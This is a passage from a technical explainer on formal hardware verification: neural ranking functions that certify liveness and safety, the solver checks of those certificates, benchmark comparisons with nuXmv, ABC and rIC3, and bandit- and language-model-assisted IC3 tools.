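| 1 | 1 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 6 | 13 |
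| 3 | 1 | 14 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 14 | 2 | 9 |
| 7 (full) | 1 | 14 | 1 | 8 |

In q1, the rank counts down to the next full state, from 14 to 1. In q2, it counts down to the next empty state. The rank is 1 more than the hand-made ranking function from the first section.

Both countdowns jump from 1 back up to 14, but these jumps don't violate condition 1 because the product has no such steps. In q1, the jump would happen as the buffer leaves the full state, but the automaton can stay in q1 only while the buffer is not full, so it has no transition when the buffer is full. The same holds for q2 when the buffer is empty. In q0 the rank is always 14, high enough that a move to q1 or q2 never raises it.

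The ranks come from these formulas, where n is the level and clamp limits a number to the range from 0 to 15:

```
q0:  14
q1:  8 + clamp(14m - 2n) + clamp(n) - clamp(14m)
q2:  1 + clamp(14m - 2n) + clamp(n)
```

Each of the three different clamp terms is one neuron, so the formulas are neural networks with one hidden layer of three neurons. For example, when the system is draining at level 5 in q2, m is 0, the first clamp replaces −10 with 0, and the rank is 1 + 0 + 5 = 6. When it is filling at level 5, the rank is 1 + 4 + 5 = 10.

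Without the clamps, no such function exists. A linear function changes by some fixed amount a whenever the level rises by one and nothing else changes. In q2 the rank has to fall both while the buffer fills from 1 to 2, which requires a negative a, and while it drains from 3 to 2, which requires a positive a. The first clamp avoids this conflict because it affects the rank only while the buffer fills.

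The conditions also have to hold in states that the buffer never visits. The formulas give a rank of 15 to q1 paired with a full buffer in draining mode and to q2 paired with an empty buffer in filling mode. That is higher than the rank of 14 in q0, but no step of the design leads into either buffer state, so the proof still holds.

### Training on random runs

Nobody writes these formulas by hand for a real design. The prototype uses the Verilator simulator to produce short random runs of the product. Each run starts in a random state of both the design and the automaton, then uses random inputs and makes a random choice wherever the automaton has several moves. For a few signals, such as reset, Giacobbe and colleagues adjusted the probabilities when an event occurred too often or too rarely.

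The tool cuts the runs into single steps. Each training example contains the registers r and automaton state q before a step, and r′ and q′ after it. Because both ranking conditions concern one step at a time, the order of the examples doesn't matter. The loss for one example is:

loss = max(0, V(r′, q′) − V(r, q) + ε · fair(q))

Here fair(q) is 1 if q is a fair state and 0 otherwise, and ε is a positive margin. Say ε is 1 and the buffer drains from level 3 to level 2 in q2. If a half-trained network ranks these states 3.5 and 3.2, the rank falls by only 0.3, so the loss is 0.7. With the ranks from the table, 4 and 3, the loss is 0.

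Training must continue until the average loss over all examples is exactly zero. A small remaining error is fine in most machine learning, but here it means that at least one sampled step still misses its target.

Each automaton state has its own network, with the same shape but different weights. The network takes one number per register and scales it to a common range using fixed factors. It then multiplies each input by a trainable factor and passes the results through hidden layers of 8 and 5 clamped neurons to a single output. With five registers, each network has roughly a hundred trainable parameters. Training adjusts one network for a number of steps while the others stay fixed, then moves to the next, cycling through them until the loss is zero.

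Zero loss only covers the sampled steps. The requirement follows only if the conditions hold on all steps.

### Whole numbers and a one-step query

The trained weights are fractions, while the hardware works on bit-vectors. Solvers can handle both together, but often slowly, so the tool converts the network to whole numbers. It multiplies each weight by 2^f, where f sets the precision, and drops the fractional part.

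With f = 4, the encoding multiplies values by 16, so a weight of 0.75 becomes 12 and a neuron value of 2.5 becomes 40. Their product, 480, contains the factor 16 twice, so the encoding shifts it right by four bits to get 30, which is 16 times the true product, 1.875. The encoding also makes the bit-vectors wide enough that no sum can overflow, because an overflow could turn a very high rank into a very low one.

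Two rewrites speed up the solver, Bitwuzla. Negative numbers slowed it down considerably, so the encoding adds up the positive and negative weights separately and subtracts once at the end. The encoding also replaces multiplications with shifts and additions. Since 12 = 8 + 4, for example, 12x becomes x shifted left by three bits plus x shifted left by two.

Rounding changes the network slightly, but it can't make the proof wrong, because the solver checks the rounded network, which is itself the proof. The margin also leaves some slack. With ε = 1 and f = 4, the training target is a drop of 16 in the scaled ranks, while the proof needs a drop of only 1.

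Writing Ṽ for the rounded network, the tool asks the solver for any pair of automaton states q and q′, any design state s and any next register values r′ such that:

Step(s, q, r′, q′) ∧ Ṽ(s, q) − fair(q) < Ṽ(r′, q′)

Step is the formula for one step of the product. Since the ranks are whole numbers, the inequality covers both conditions. It holds for a non-fair q when the rank rises, and for a fair q when the rank fails to fall by at least 1. If the solver proves that no such step exists, V is a valid ranking function and the design satisfies Φ. The result holds for runs of any length, although the solver checks only one step.

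If the solver finds such a step, the tool adds it to the training examples and trains again. Only four of the 194 benchmark tasks needed this. In all the others that reached the solver, the first network to fit the random samples was also correct on every step.

A bad step shows that the network is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the design is wrong. If the requirement is false, no valid ranking function exists, and the tool never reaches an answer. A user who suspects a bug needs a different tool, such as a bounded model checker. Even when a valid ranking function exists, the tool may not find it. In theory, a large enough network could store the right rank for every state, but for real designs that network would be far too big.

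### Results on 194 tasks

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on ten common hardware designs. They varied parameters such as the size of a counter to get 194 tasks, each with a five-hour time limit. They compared the method with nuXmv and ABC, the top performers on liveness in the hardware model checking competition, and with two widely used commercial tools that the paper does not name. One of the commercial tools solved none of the tasks and is not in the table.

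| Design | What must happen infinitely often | Tasks | Neural | Commercial | nuXmv | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray counter | It signals the end of a cycle | 33 | 33 | 22 | 24 | 13 |
| Delay | It raises a signal | 32 | 32 | 19 | 24 | 6 |
| Seven-segment display | One display, or each of two, has its turn | 30 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| I2C timing | It stretches the clock | 20 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
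| Thermocouple reader | It fetches data | 17 | 17 | 17 | 12 | 7 |
| Load-store unit | It signals a switch from load to store | 16 | 15 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| LCD controller | It is ready | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Pulse-width modulator | Its output is low | 12 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| VGA controller | It enables the display | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| UART transmitter | It waits for new data | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
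| Total | | 194 | 180 | 156 | 117 | 57 |

Almost all of these requirements are conditional. Repeated resets can stop any counter from finishing, so the requirement for the delay circuit, for example, is F G ¬reset → G F signal, which means that if the resets eventually stop, the signal must come infinitely often.

The neural method was faster than both academic tools on 67% of the tasks, and at least ten times faster on 34%. It needed less than eight minutes per task to solve as many tasks as nuXmv solved in five hours. It was faster than the better commercial tool on 75% of the tasks.

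The individual running times show that the neural method's lead over the commercial tool comes from the 53 tasks with a compound requirement, for example that both displays have their turn, or that a signal comes on and then goes off again at the next step. The neural method solved all 53, nuXmv solved 33 and the commercial tool solved 17. The other 141 tasks require one simple event to happen infinitely often. Of these, the commercial tool solved 139 and the neural method 127.

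Which tool is faster also depends on the size of the design. The delay circuit comes in 16 sizes, and on the simple requirement the commercial tool took about 800 seconds for each of the 14 largest. Over the same sizes, the neural method's time grew from 80 seconds to 8,684, and it was slower than the commercial tool on the three largest. On most of the other designs, the commercial tool also overtakes the neural method as size grows. For simple requirements on large designs, the commercial tool looks like the better choice.

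The 194 tasks are only ten designs at many sizes, and most are built around counters, which suit a ranking function that does arithmetic on register values. Giacobbe and colleagues chose standard textbook patterns and warn that the results may not carry over to other workloads. The 2024 method also lost its lead over nuXmv when *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (2025), by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, reran the 194 tasks. The 2024 method and a newer version of nuXmv each solved 172.

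### Why all ten VGA tasks failed

The VGA controller drives a display using two counters, one for the current pixel's horizontal position and one for its vertical position. On all ten tasks, training got stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss even though much better weights exist. The loss stopped falling within minutes and stayed above zero for the rest of the five hours.

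In one experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues got much better results by replacing the separate networks with a single shared one that receives the automaton state as an extra input. This network solved nine of the ten VGA tasks, taking 82 seconds on the smallest.

The original networks were large enough for those nine tasks, but gradient descent failed to find suitable weights. For any fixed automaton state, the extra input is a constant, which a separate network can absorb into the biases of its first hidden layer. Apart from rounding, separate networks can therefore represent everything that the shared one can.

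The shared network isn't a general fix, because it solved only 39% of all tasks, compared with 93% for the standard setup. Changing the size of the hidden layers didn't help overall either:

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Standard: separate networks, hidden layers of 8 and 5 | 93% |
| Hidden layers of 15 and 8 | 74% |
| Hidden layers of 5 and 3 | 63% |
| Single shared network | 39% |
| Hidden layers of 3 and 2 | 25% |
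| Fully connected layer in place of the trainable input factors | 24% |

The larger network solved four VGA tasks but did worse overall, and it was slower than the standard one on 97% of the tasks it solved. The six setups together solved all but five of the 194 tasks. With spare processors, running all six in parallel would do better than running any one of them, and it would still be sound because the solver rejects networks that don't work.

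Besides the VGA tasks, the standard setup failed on four others, each the largest or second-largest version of its design. One did not train and three ran out of time.

### Where the time goes

Checking the proof takes most of the time in this method, although the first section described it as the easy part. Training usually took under five minutes, and under one minute on 70% of the tasks. The solver's check took longer than training on 97% of the tasks, and at least ten times longer on 46%. For the largest Gray counter, with the requirement that its signal comes on and then goes off, training took 36 seconds and the whole task took almost two and a half hours.

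The query covers only one step, but it includes the design and the arithmetic of the networks before and after the step, and the solver has to rule out every combination of register values. This is still easier than the original problem, at least for the academic tools. ABC, nuXmv and the commercial tool all failed to solve that Gray counter task within five hours.

On easy problems, the overhead of sampling, training and checking makes the neural method slower than its competitors. The UART transmitter, for example, sends the contents of a register one bit at a time. It does no arithmetic on that register, so a wider register barely makes the problem harder for a conventional checker. All three competitors solved every UART task within a few seconds, while the neural method took between half a minute and half an hour.

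### What the method cannot prove

The network needs whole numbers as inputs, such as the level of the buffer. This rules out designs that exist only as bit-level netlists (lists of individual gates and wires) in a format like AIGER. Giacobbe and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, since most modern verification tools start from Verilog code, where the numbers have not yet been split into bits.

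The lack of support for safety properties is more serious. Suppose the requirement is that the level never exceeds 10. The automaton for its negation moves to a fair state once the level exceeds 10 and stays there forever, whatever happens next. The rank would have to fall at every step from then on, so no ranking function can satisfy condition 2 in that state. The proof must instead show that the product never reaches the fair state. This requires an inductive invariant, which the 2024 method can neither find nor use.

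Some liveness proofs fail for the same reason. The method doesn't take the initial state into account, so it can only prove requirements that hold from every state of the design, reachable or not. This restriction doesn't matter for the three-bit buffer, which empties from any state. But the four-bit buffer from the first section would never empty if it were filling at level 9. Although that state is unreachable, the method can't exclude it without the invariant "level ≤ 7", so no amount of training would produce a valid ranking function.

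## One network that proves safety and liveness together

The four-bit buffer never fills at level 9, but the 2024 method had to rank that state anyway, and no valid rank exists for it. In 2025, Giacobbe and colleagues fixed this by adding a threshold, κ (kappa). The network still gives every state of the product a value. The invariant consists of the states whose value is at most κ, and each one's value is its rank. States with higher values play no part in the proof.

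This network is called a neural partially-ranking function because it ranks only some of the states. It can prove safety properties, liveness properties and mixtures of the two, which together cover all of LTL.

### How one inequality gives two proofs

Write V(s, q) for the value of design state s paired with automaton state q. As before, fair(q) is 1 if q is fair and 0 otherwise. The network has to meet two conditions:

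1. Initiation: V(s, q0) ≤ κ for every initial state s of the design, where q0 is the automaton's start state.
2. Ranking: for every step from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with V(s, q) ≤ κ, V(s, q) ≥ V(s′, q′) + fair(q).

The ranking condition implicitly defines an invariant, the set of states whose value is at most κ. If a state is in this set, its successor's value is no higher, so the successor is in the set too. Initiation puts every initial state in the set, so the set is an inductive invariant and contains every reachable state.

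Inside the set, the ranks satisfy the same conditions as in the 2024 paper, so the same argument shows that no run visits fair states infinitely often.

To prove that the four-bit buffer empties infinitely often, we can keep the ranks from the previous section's table for levels 0 to 7, give every state with a higher level the value 16, and set κ to 15. Filling at level 9 is then outside the invariant and needs no rank.

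Safety is even simpler to prove. For the requirement that the level never exceeds 10, κ can be 0. States with a level of 7 or less get the value 0 when paired with the automaton's start state, and all other pairs get 1. The start state isn't fair, so the solver only has to confirm that no step leads from a pair with value 0 to one with value 1. This is the same check as for the invariant "level ≤ 7" in the first section.

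### A counter that needs both

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate the method with a six-bit counter c that starts at 0, adds 1 at every step and wraps from 63 back to 0. Signal a is on while c is below 60, and signal b is on when c is 60. The requirement, a U b ("a until b"), has a safety part (a must stay on until b turns on) and a liveness part (b must eventually turn on).

The automaton for the negated requirement has three states:

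- q0 is the start state and is fair. The automaton stays there while a is on and b is off.
- q1 is not fair. The automaton moves there from q0 when b comes on, which means the run has met the requirement, and stays forever.
- q2 is fair. The automaton moves there from q0 when both signals are off, which means that a stopped too early, and stays forever.

A run violates the requirement if the automaton waits in q0 forever or ends up in q2. With κ = 61, these values prove that neither happens:

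| Counter | q0 | q1 | q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 0 | outside |
| 1 | 60 | 0 | outside |
| 2 | 59 | 0 | outside |
| … | … | 0 | outside |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | outside |
| 61 to 63 | outside | 0 | outside |

The rank starts at 61 and falls by 1 at each step until it reaches 1, when the counter is at 60. Then b comes on, the automaton moves to q1, and the rank becomes 0. The counter cycles forever, but q1 isn't fair, so the rank can stay at 0.

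The threshold is needed because of the q2 column. Once the automaton is in q2, the counter cycles through all 64 values, and every state on this loop is fair. The rank would have to fall 64 times and end up where it began, which is impossible. The 2024 method had to rank these states too, so it could never prove this requirement, even though the requirement is true.

The only way into the loop is from q0 with the counter at 61, 62 or 63. Those three states are unreachable, because the automaton leaves q0 when the counter is at 60. The invariant excludes them and the whole loop, and keeps the other 125 of the product's 192 states, which in this example are exactly the reachable ones. An invariant may also include unreachable states, as long as none of them leads to a loop through a fair state.

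No linear function works for q0. It would have to decrease at every step from 0 to 60, so it would be lower at 61 than at 60. The invariant would then include 61 and its successor in q2.

### Linear functions behind a mask

The 2024 networks used clamped neurons to get around this kind of limit. The new architecture has two branches that both read the design's registers. One branch computes m linear functions. The other is a small network whose m binary outputs act as a mask. The network's value is the sum of the linear functions whose mask bit is 1. The mask can split the states into up to 2^m regions, each with its own linear function. Each automaton state has its own weights, but all of them share κ.

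For the counter, one mask bit is enough. Subtracting 62 from κ and from every value changes nothing, since the conditions only compare values. This makes κ equal to −1 and the value in q1 equal to −62, and every state outside the invariant can have the value 0. The network for q0 is then:

```
mask  = 1 if 121 - 2c > 0, otherwise 0
value = mask * (-1 - c)
```

At 60, the mask is 1 and the value is −61. At 61, the mask is 0, so the value is 0, which is above the threshold.

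With more mask bits, a rank can be a sum of functions. In q2, the buffer's rank at level n is 1 + n, plus 14 − 2n while the buffer is filling. When it is filling at level 5, its rank is 6 + 4 = 10, as in the earlier table.

### Training with a solver

Gradient descent adjusts weights by following slopes, but a mask bit that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope. Giacobbe and colleagues instead train the network with a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which searches for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, with some of the numbers restricted to integers. The unknowns are κ and the weights, and every sampled step of the product adds inequalities.

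It isn't obvious that the inequalities can be linear, because a neural network multiplies its weights by other values. In the first layer, those values are the register values in a sample, which are known. If the counter is at 60, its product with the weight w is 60w. In deeper layers, a weight is multiplied by the output of another neuron, and both are unknown.

The solution is to let hidden neurons output only +1 or −1, so the product z can only be w or −w. Let u be 1 if the neuron's output is +1 and 0 if it is −1, and let P be the largest size that a weight may have. Four linear inequalities then determine z:

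- z − w ≤ 2P(1 − u)
- z − w ≥ −2P(1 − u)
- z + w ≤ 2Pu
- z + w ≥ −2Pu

If u is 1, the first two force z to equal w. The last two only require z + w to be between −2P and 2P, which is always true. If u is 0, the pairs swap roles, so z equals −w. The mask bits are handled similarly, because each one either passes on its linear function or replaces it with 0.

The 2024 tool rounded its network's weights after training. The new tool's solver searches only for integer weights, so no rounding is needed.

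Another advantage is that the solver can report that no weights of the allowed size fit the samples. On the VGA controller, by contrast, the 2024 training was stuck in a local minimum for hours. The new tool starts with a linear function for each automaton state. If none fits, it adds one neuron on the mask side, then another after each further failure, and stops after five attempts. A failure can mean that the certificate needs a larger network or that the requirement is false, and the tool can't determine which.

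The bound P must be chosen in advance. Giacobbe and colleagues used eight candidates, from 1 to twice the largest value any register can hold. For the counter, the largest register value is 63, so the largest candidate is 126. The mask above needs a weight of 121, so only that candidate is big enough.

### Starting with no data

The tool begins with an empty dataset, so any weights fit. Suppose the MILP solver first returns zeros for everything, including κ. The SMT solver Bitwuzla then checks both conditions over all states. Initiation holds for the counter, since 0 ≤ 0, but ranking fails because the value doesn't drop when the product leaves a fair state.

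The tool runs a separate query for each pair of automaton states, so one round can find several bad steps. Here it finds four: one that stays in q0, one from q0 to q1, one from q0 to q2, and one that stays in q2. The tool adds them to the dataset and retrains the network. It repeats this until Bitwuzla finds no bad step, which completes the proof.

The 2024 method, by contrast, relied on random steps and rarely needed a counterexample. Keeping the dataset small matters more for the new method, because each sampled state adds its own copies of variables such as u and z to the MILP. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried starting with 10, 25 or 50 random samples, which made almost no difference.

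### Results on 634 tasks

The new benchmark keeps the ten designs and 194 liveness tasks from 2024. It adds an eleventh design, Blink, which switches an LED on and off, as well as safety and combined requirements for all eleven designs. A typical combined requirement is that once the thermocouple reader pauses, it stays paused until it fetches data, and that it eventually fetches data.

The conventional competitors were nuXmv, ABC and rIC3, a newer checker based on IC3. Every tool had five hours per task.

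| Requirements | Tasks | New neural method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC | 2024 neural method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 | – |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 | 172 |
| Combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 | – |
| Total | 634 | 554 | 540 | 435 | 380 | – |

For pure safety tasks, there is little reason to use the neural method. It solved fewer tasks than any conventional tool and was faster than nuXmv on only 17% of them. Most of the tasks were easy, and on 80% of them both the neural method and the fastest conventional tool finished within a second.

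The new method's advantage on the other two classes is mostly speed. This table compares it with whichever other tool was fastest on each task:

| Faster than the best other tool | Liveness | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| By any amount | 66% of tasks | 61% of tasks |
| At least 10 times | 46% | 52% |
| At least 100 times | 29% | 43% |
| At least 1,000 times | 11% | 36% |
| At least 10,000 times | 4% | 27% |
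| At least 100,000 times | 1% | 6% |

With a five-hour limit, a 100,000-fold speedup is possible only if the neural method finishes in under 0.2 seconds. Given seven seconds per task, the method solved as many liveness tasks as nuXmv did in five hours. For combined tasks, it needed 56 seconds. Every other tool ran out of time on 18% of the combined tasks.

The comparison probably favors the neural method for two reasons. ABC and rIC3 received the designs as AIGER circuits, which split the counters into single bits, while the neural method works with whole numbers. The comparison also left out the commercial tool that did best on simple liveness requirements in 2024.

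The 2024 method no longer leads nuXmv. On the larger set of liveness tasks, it solved 172, while a newer version of nuXmv solved 180. Blink accounts for the whole difference, since nuXmv solved eight of Blink's 25 liveness tasks and the 2024 method solved none.

The 2024 method's results on individual designs also changed a lot in the rerun. It solved nine of the ten VGA tasks, up from zero, but only three of the 14 LCD tasks, down from all 14, so the rerun probably used a different configuration. The new method solved 178 of the original 194 tasks and was at least ten times faster than the 2024 method on 88% of all liveness tasks.

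### Where it fails, and why

All 80 of the new method's failures come from six of the 33 combinations of design and requirement class:

| Design | Requirements | Tasks | New neural method | nuXmv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load-store unit | Liveness | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Blink | Liveness | 25 | 14 | 8 |
| I2C timing | Safety | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| I2C timing | Combined | 20 | 3 | 16 |
| Seven-segment display | Combined | 15 | 9 | 15 |
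| Blink | Combined | 25 | 11 | 20 |
| The other 27 combinations | | 513 | 513 | 449 |

The method's success depended on the type of task as well as the design. It solved none of the load-store unit's liveness tasks but all 32 of its combined tasks. For I2C timing, it solved all 20 liveness tasks but only four of the 20 safety tasks, which were easy for the conventional tools. The 2024 method solved 15 of the 16 load-store liveness tasks, so ranking functions exist for those 15, but the new tool didn't find them.

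Much of the problem comes from the MILP solver, Gurobi. Only two of the failures were timeouts. In the others, Gurobi crashed, found no solution within the allowed sizes, or returned weights that gave different results when the tool recomputed them. Such numerical errors reduce the number of tasks solved but can't produce a false proof, because Bitwuzla checks every network that the tool accepts.

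SMT solvers can also do the training. Giacobbe and colleagues tried three of them on the same tasks:

| Training solver | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Z3 | 96% |
| CVC5 | 88% |
| Gurobi | 87% |
| MathSAT | 81% |

Gurobi was on average seven times faster than Z3 on the tasks it solved, and all the other results in this section use Gurobi. Z3 left only about 25 of the 634 tasks unsolved, so a suitable network exists within the same architecture for most of the 80 tasks that Gurobi failed to solve. Z3 is the better choice for a user who cares more about coverage than speed, and running both is another option.

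### How neural are these proofs?

Giacobbe and colleagues also tested a version that stops if the plain linear functions fail. It solved 48% of the tasks, each within nine seconds, while the full method solved 87%. More than half of the full method's proofs therefore use only one linear function for each automaton state, without a mask. In the rest, the mask has a few neurons.

Tools that prove program termination have long used linear and piecewise linear ranking functions, and Giacobbe and colleagues place their architecture in that tradition. The ablation shows that many tasks need piecewise linear functions rather than purely linear ones, but it doesn't show that large networks would help. The speed seems to come from keeping the network and the dataset small enough for an exact solver.

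This also makes the certificates much easier to inspect than most neural networks. An engineer could read the counter's certificate above and see why it works, but would be less likely to do so with the 2024 method's 13 clamped neurons per automaton state.

### Beyond textbook designs

The eleven designs are still textbook circuits, so the earlier caution about other workloads applies here. The method also excludes most ordinary software because it doesn't support arrays or strings whose length is a parameter, procedure calls, or data structures that grow while the system runs. The network needs a fixed-length list of numbers as input. A counter provides one number, but a memory with 1,024 words would need 1,024 inputs, even if the requirement concerned only one word at a time.

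Networks-on-chip, which carry messages between the parts of a processor, are still hard to model check. *NoC-Out* (2026), which presents a verified library of such networks, describes liveness as "unbearable to check" with model checkers even for a 2×2 network. The library instead has a general theorem that covers networks of every size. For large designs, Giacobbe and colleagues suggest proving the parts separately and combining the proofs.

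Independent tests of the neural method are hard to arrange. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, 2025) reports that the competition brought back its liveness track that year, but only for bit-level circuits, which lack the whole numbers that the network reads. nuXmv was the only competing entrant and solved 220 of 264 problems. Biere and colleagues list a word-level liveness track among their plans for a future edition, and the neural method could be well suited to it.

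A follow-up paper, *Verification of model-checking techniques in Lean* (Kuhn, January 2026), presents a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, of Vardi's result that a ranking function can establish any LTL property. The proof covers both finite and infinite systems and extends to neural ranking functions. This makes the argument behind the certificates more trustworthy, but a verdict on a real design also depends on Bitwuzla and on the programs that translate the design and the requirement into formulas.

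Giacobbe also has a larger project on certificates for AI systems. Its funding page, Manifund's *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, lists about £1.17 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The biggest challenge, according to the page, is the curse of dimensionality (in effect, state explosion). The project includes plans to test certificates at scale.

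Conventional liveness checkers are improving too. *Infinite-State Liveness Checking with rlive* builds on rlive, a recent SAT-based algorithm that solved more problems than other engines on standard benchmarks.

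## Machine learning inside conventional model checkers

In the last two sections, a trained network was the proof. A conventional model checker can also use learning, building the proof itself and relying on the learned component only to choose where to search. A bad choice slows the search but doesn't make the verdict wrong. Most of this work uses IC3, the algorithm that proved the four-bit buffer safe in the first section.

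### How IC3 turns one state into a lemma

IC3 keeps a list of proof obligations. An obligation (s, i) is the task of showing that no run reaches state s within i steps. IC3 asks a solver whether frame i − 1 contains a predecessor of s, using this formula, where T is the transition relation and the prime marks the next state:

F(i−1) ∧ T ∧ s′

If there is a predecessor p, IC3 adds the obligation (p, i − 1) and works on that first. If there is none, it can block s by adding a lemma to frames 1 to i.

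IC3 generalizes the lemma by dropping facts, as it did on the buffer, to exclude more states than s alone. The lemma is a clause requiring at least one of the remaining facts to be false, so each dropped fact doubles the number of excluded states. The shorter clause c must still pass initiation and relative consecution, which is the check F(i−1) ∧ c ∧ T ⇒ c′.

The order in which IC3 drops facts affects which lemma it learns. For example, when IC3 blocks the buffer's state at level 10 with "fill" as the last action, the clause at frame 1 only has to allow the initial state and its one successor, level 1 after a fill. If IC3 starts by dropping the last action and works toward the top bit, it ends with the lemma from the first section, "the top bit is never 1". If it starts from the top bit, it drops three facts and ends with "the level is never even after a fill". This lemma is true after one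 step but false after two, when the level is 2, so IC3 can't push it to frame 2. There IC3 finds the state at level 10 again, this time with a predecessor at level 9, and has to block the predecessor too.

That lemma is over-generalized. Dropping too few facts is also costly, because IC3 then has to block many similar states separately.

IC3 can also do extra work to get a stronger lemma. When the solver rejects an attempt to drop a literal, it returns a state that prevents the drop. If that state is unreachable, IC3 can block it and try the drop again. The CtgDown method does this, with limits on how many such states it tries to block and how deeply it recurses. The best limits vary between problems and even within one proof.

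### A bandit that chooses the strategy

*A-IC3* (April 2026) treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has several machines with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Each round, the gambler chooses between the machine that has paid best so far and another that might pay more. In the contextual version, the gambler also gets some information before each round, and the best machine can depend on it.

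In A-IC3, each machine, or arm, is a generalization strategy, and each round produces one lemma. There are seven arms. One never tries to block obstructing states, three use fixed limits, and three adjust their limits to how often IC3 has run into the current state. The context x consists of seven measurements and a constant, including the number of facts in the state, the number of waiting obligations and the number of clauses in the frame. A standard algorithm, LinUCB, gives each arm a score and picks the highest:

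score(a) = θₐ · x + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

The first term estimates the arm's reward from its past results. The second is larger when the arm has rarely been tried in similar situations, which encourages exploration. The weights θₐ and the matrix Aₐ are reset for every problem and updated after every lemma, so there is no training beforehand.

The reward favors short clauses that IC3 can push far. Suppose a strategy cuts a clause from 20 facts to 5, and IC3 pushes it from frame 2 to frame 6 when the last frame is 10. The clause shrank by 75% and moved half the possible distance, so the reward is 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.5 ≈ 0.66, plus a bonus of 0.2 for doing well on both.

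The test used 914 problems from the hardware model checking competitions of 2020, 2024 and 2025, with one processor core and one hour per problem. All four versions run inside rIC3. The PAR-2 score is the average time in seconds, with each timeout counted as two hours.

| Strategy in rIC3 | Solved | Proved safe | PAR-2, 2020 | PAR-2, 2024 | PAR-2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 603 | 464 | 1,872 | 3,211 | 2,587 |
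| CtgDown | 629 | 478 | 1,719 | 3,016 | 2,309 |
| DynAMic (hand-written switching rule) | 627 | 479 | 1,618 | 3,062 | 2,376 |
| A-IC3 (bandit) | 653 | 499 | 1,480 | 2,822 | 2,201 |

The bandit solved 24 more problems than CtgDown, the best alternative. (The abstract gives the smallest gain as 26, but that is the margin over DynAMic.) The gain is modest, but it holds in all three years and comes from changing only one decision inside a leading checker.

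The gain may be smaller for a user with many cores, who can run several strategies in parallel. The same team entered a checker called aIC3 in the 2025 competition, where every tool had 16 cores. Preiner and colleagues published the results without stating whether aIC3 used the bandit. aIC3 solved 250 of 330 bit-level safety problems, and rIC3 won with 274. But aIC3 was the fastest tool on 130 problems, compared with 44 for rIC3. Another entrant, Btor2-Select, uses machine learning to pick a whole algorithm for each problem, and it came third in both word-level tracks.

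### Lemmas from a language model

Whatever strategy the bandit picks, the result is still a clause about single bits, and some simple facts become enormous when written that way. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit with inputs a, b and c. It first stores r1 = a + b, r2 = c, r3 = a + c and r4 = b. One cycle later it stores d1 = r1 + r2 and d2 = r3 + r4, and d1 must always equal d2.

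The proof needs one extra fact, r1 + r2 = r3 + r4, which is true because both sides equal a + b + c. Expressing this fact as clauses takes eight clauses for the lowest bits alone, to exclude every combination with an odd number of ones. Each higher bit also depends on the carries from all the bits below it, so the number of clauses grows exponentially with register width. For 16-bit registers, the number is at least on the order of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000.

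CIll gives a language model, GPT-5.2, the design's source code and lets it add helper facts like this one. It then works in rounds:

1. A bounded model checker spends 15 seconds looking for a run that violates a fact. If it finds one, the language model has to revise the fact.
2. IC3 tries to prove each fact separately, assuming the others. If it proves all of them, including the original requirement, the proof is complete, because none of them can be the first to fail.
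3. If IC3 runs out of time, k-induction looks for a short sequence of states in which all the facts hold until one fails at the end.
4. The language model studies this sequence and changes the helpers or adds new ones. A solver confirms that the new set rules the sequence out.

The language model is not allowed to edit the design or add assumptions. Either change would let it prove the requirement for a different circuit, much like writing "level ≤ 10" into the definition of the buffer.

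Su and colleagues tested CIll on three small open-source RISC-V processors, using 222 checks that the processors follow the instruction set. Three conventional engines, each with five hours per check, left 76 unsolved:

| Processor | Checks | Unsolved by conventional engines | Of these, proved by CIll |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERV | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| PicoRV32 | 85 | 38 | 38 (one after the time limit) |
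| SERV | 42 | 33 | 0 |

These checks replace multiplication and division with simpler bitwise operations. CIll failed on all eight PicoRV32 checks that used the real operations, because its IC3 engine splits 32-bit multiplication into single bits. SERV is hard because it processes one bit at a time. An addition takes about 32 cycles, and a wrong helper may fail only after nearly 100, so the quick bounded check usually misses such errors.

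Su and colleagues also reused helpers between instructions. Proving the PicoRV32 check for "add immediate" took about two hours from scratch, but only 20 minutes when a person adapted the helpers from "add".

*Agentic-IC3* (September 2026) puts a language model inside the IC3 loop, where it helps generalize predecessors and lemmas. In one example, two copies of a controller must finish at the same time. A conventional engine generalized a bad state to "the lowest bit of the first copy's state is 0", which holds only at the start. The language model proposed "both copies are in the same state", which helps at every step. The model can also define new quantities to track, such as the sum of two counters, and abandon unproductive proposals.

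With GPT-5.6 Sol and one hour per problem, Agentic-IC3 solved 10 of 14 problems. Most of the 14 were chosen because they are hard for conventional engines. rIC3 and A-IC3 each solved five, so A-IC3's bandit lost its advantage over rIC3 on this small set. Agentic-IC3 proved a PicoRV32 check of the program counter in 42 seconds, where CIll had taken 18 minutes with an older language model. It failed on the subtraction check, which CIll had proved in three and a half hours. Agentic-IC3 spent 87% of its time on the solved problems waiting for the language model, which made it seven times slower than rIC3 on an easy multiplier.

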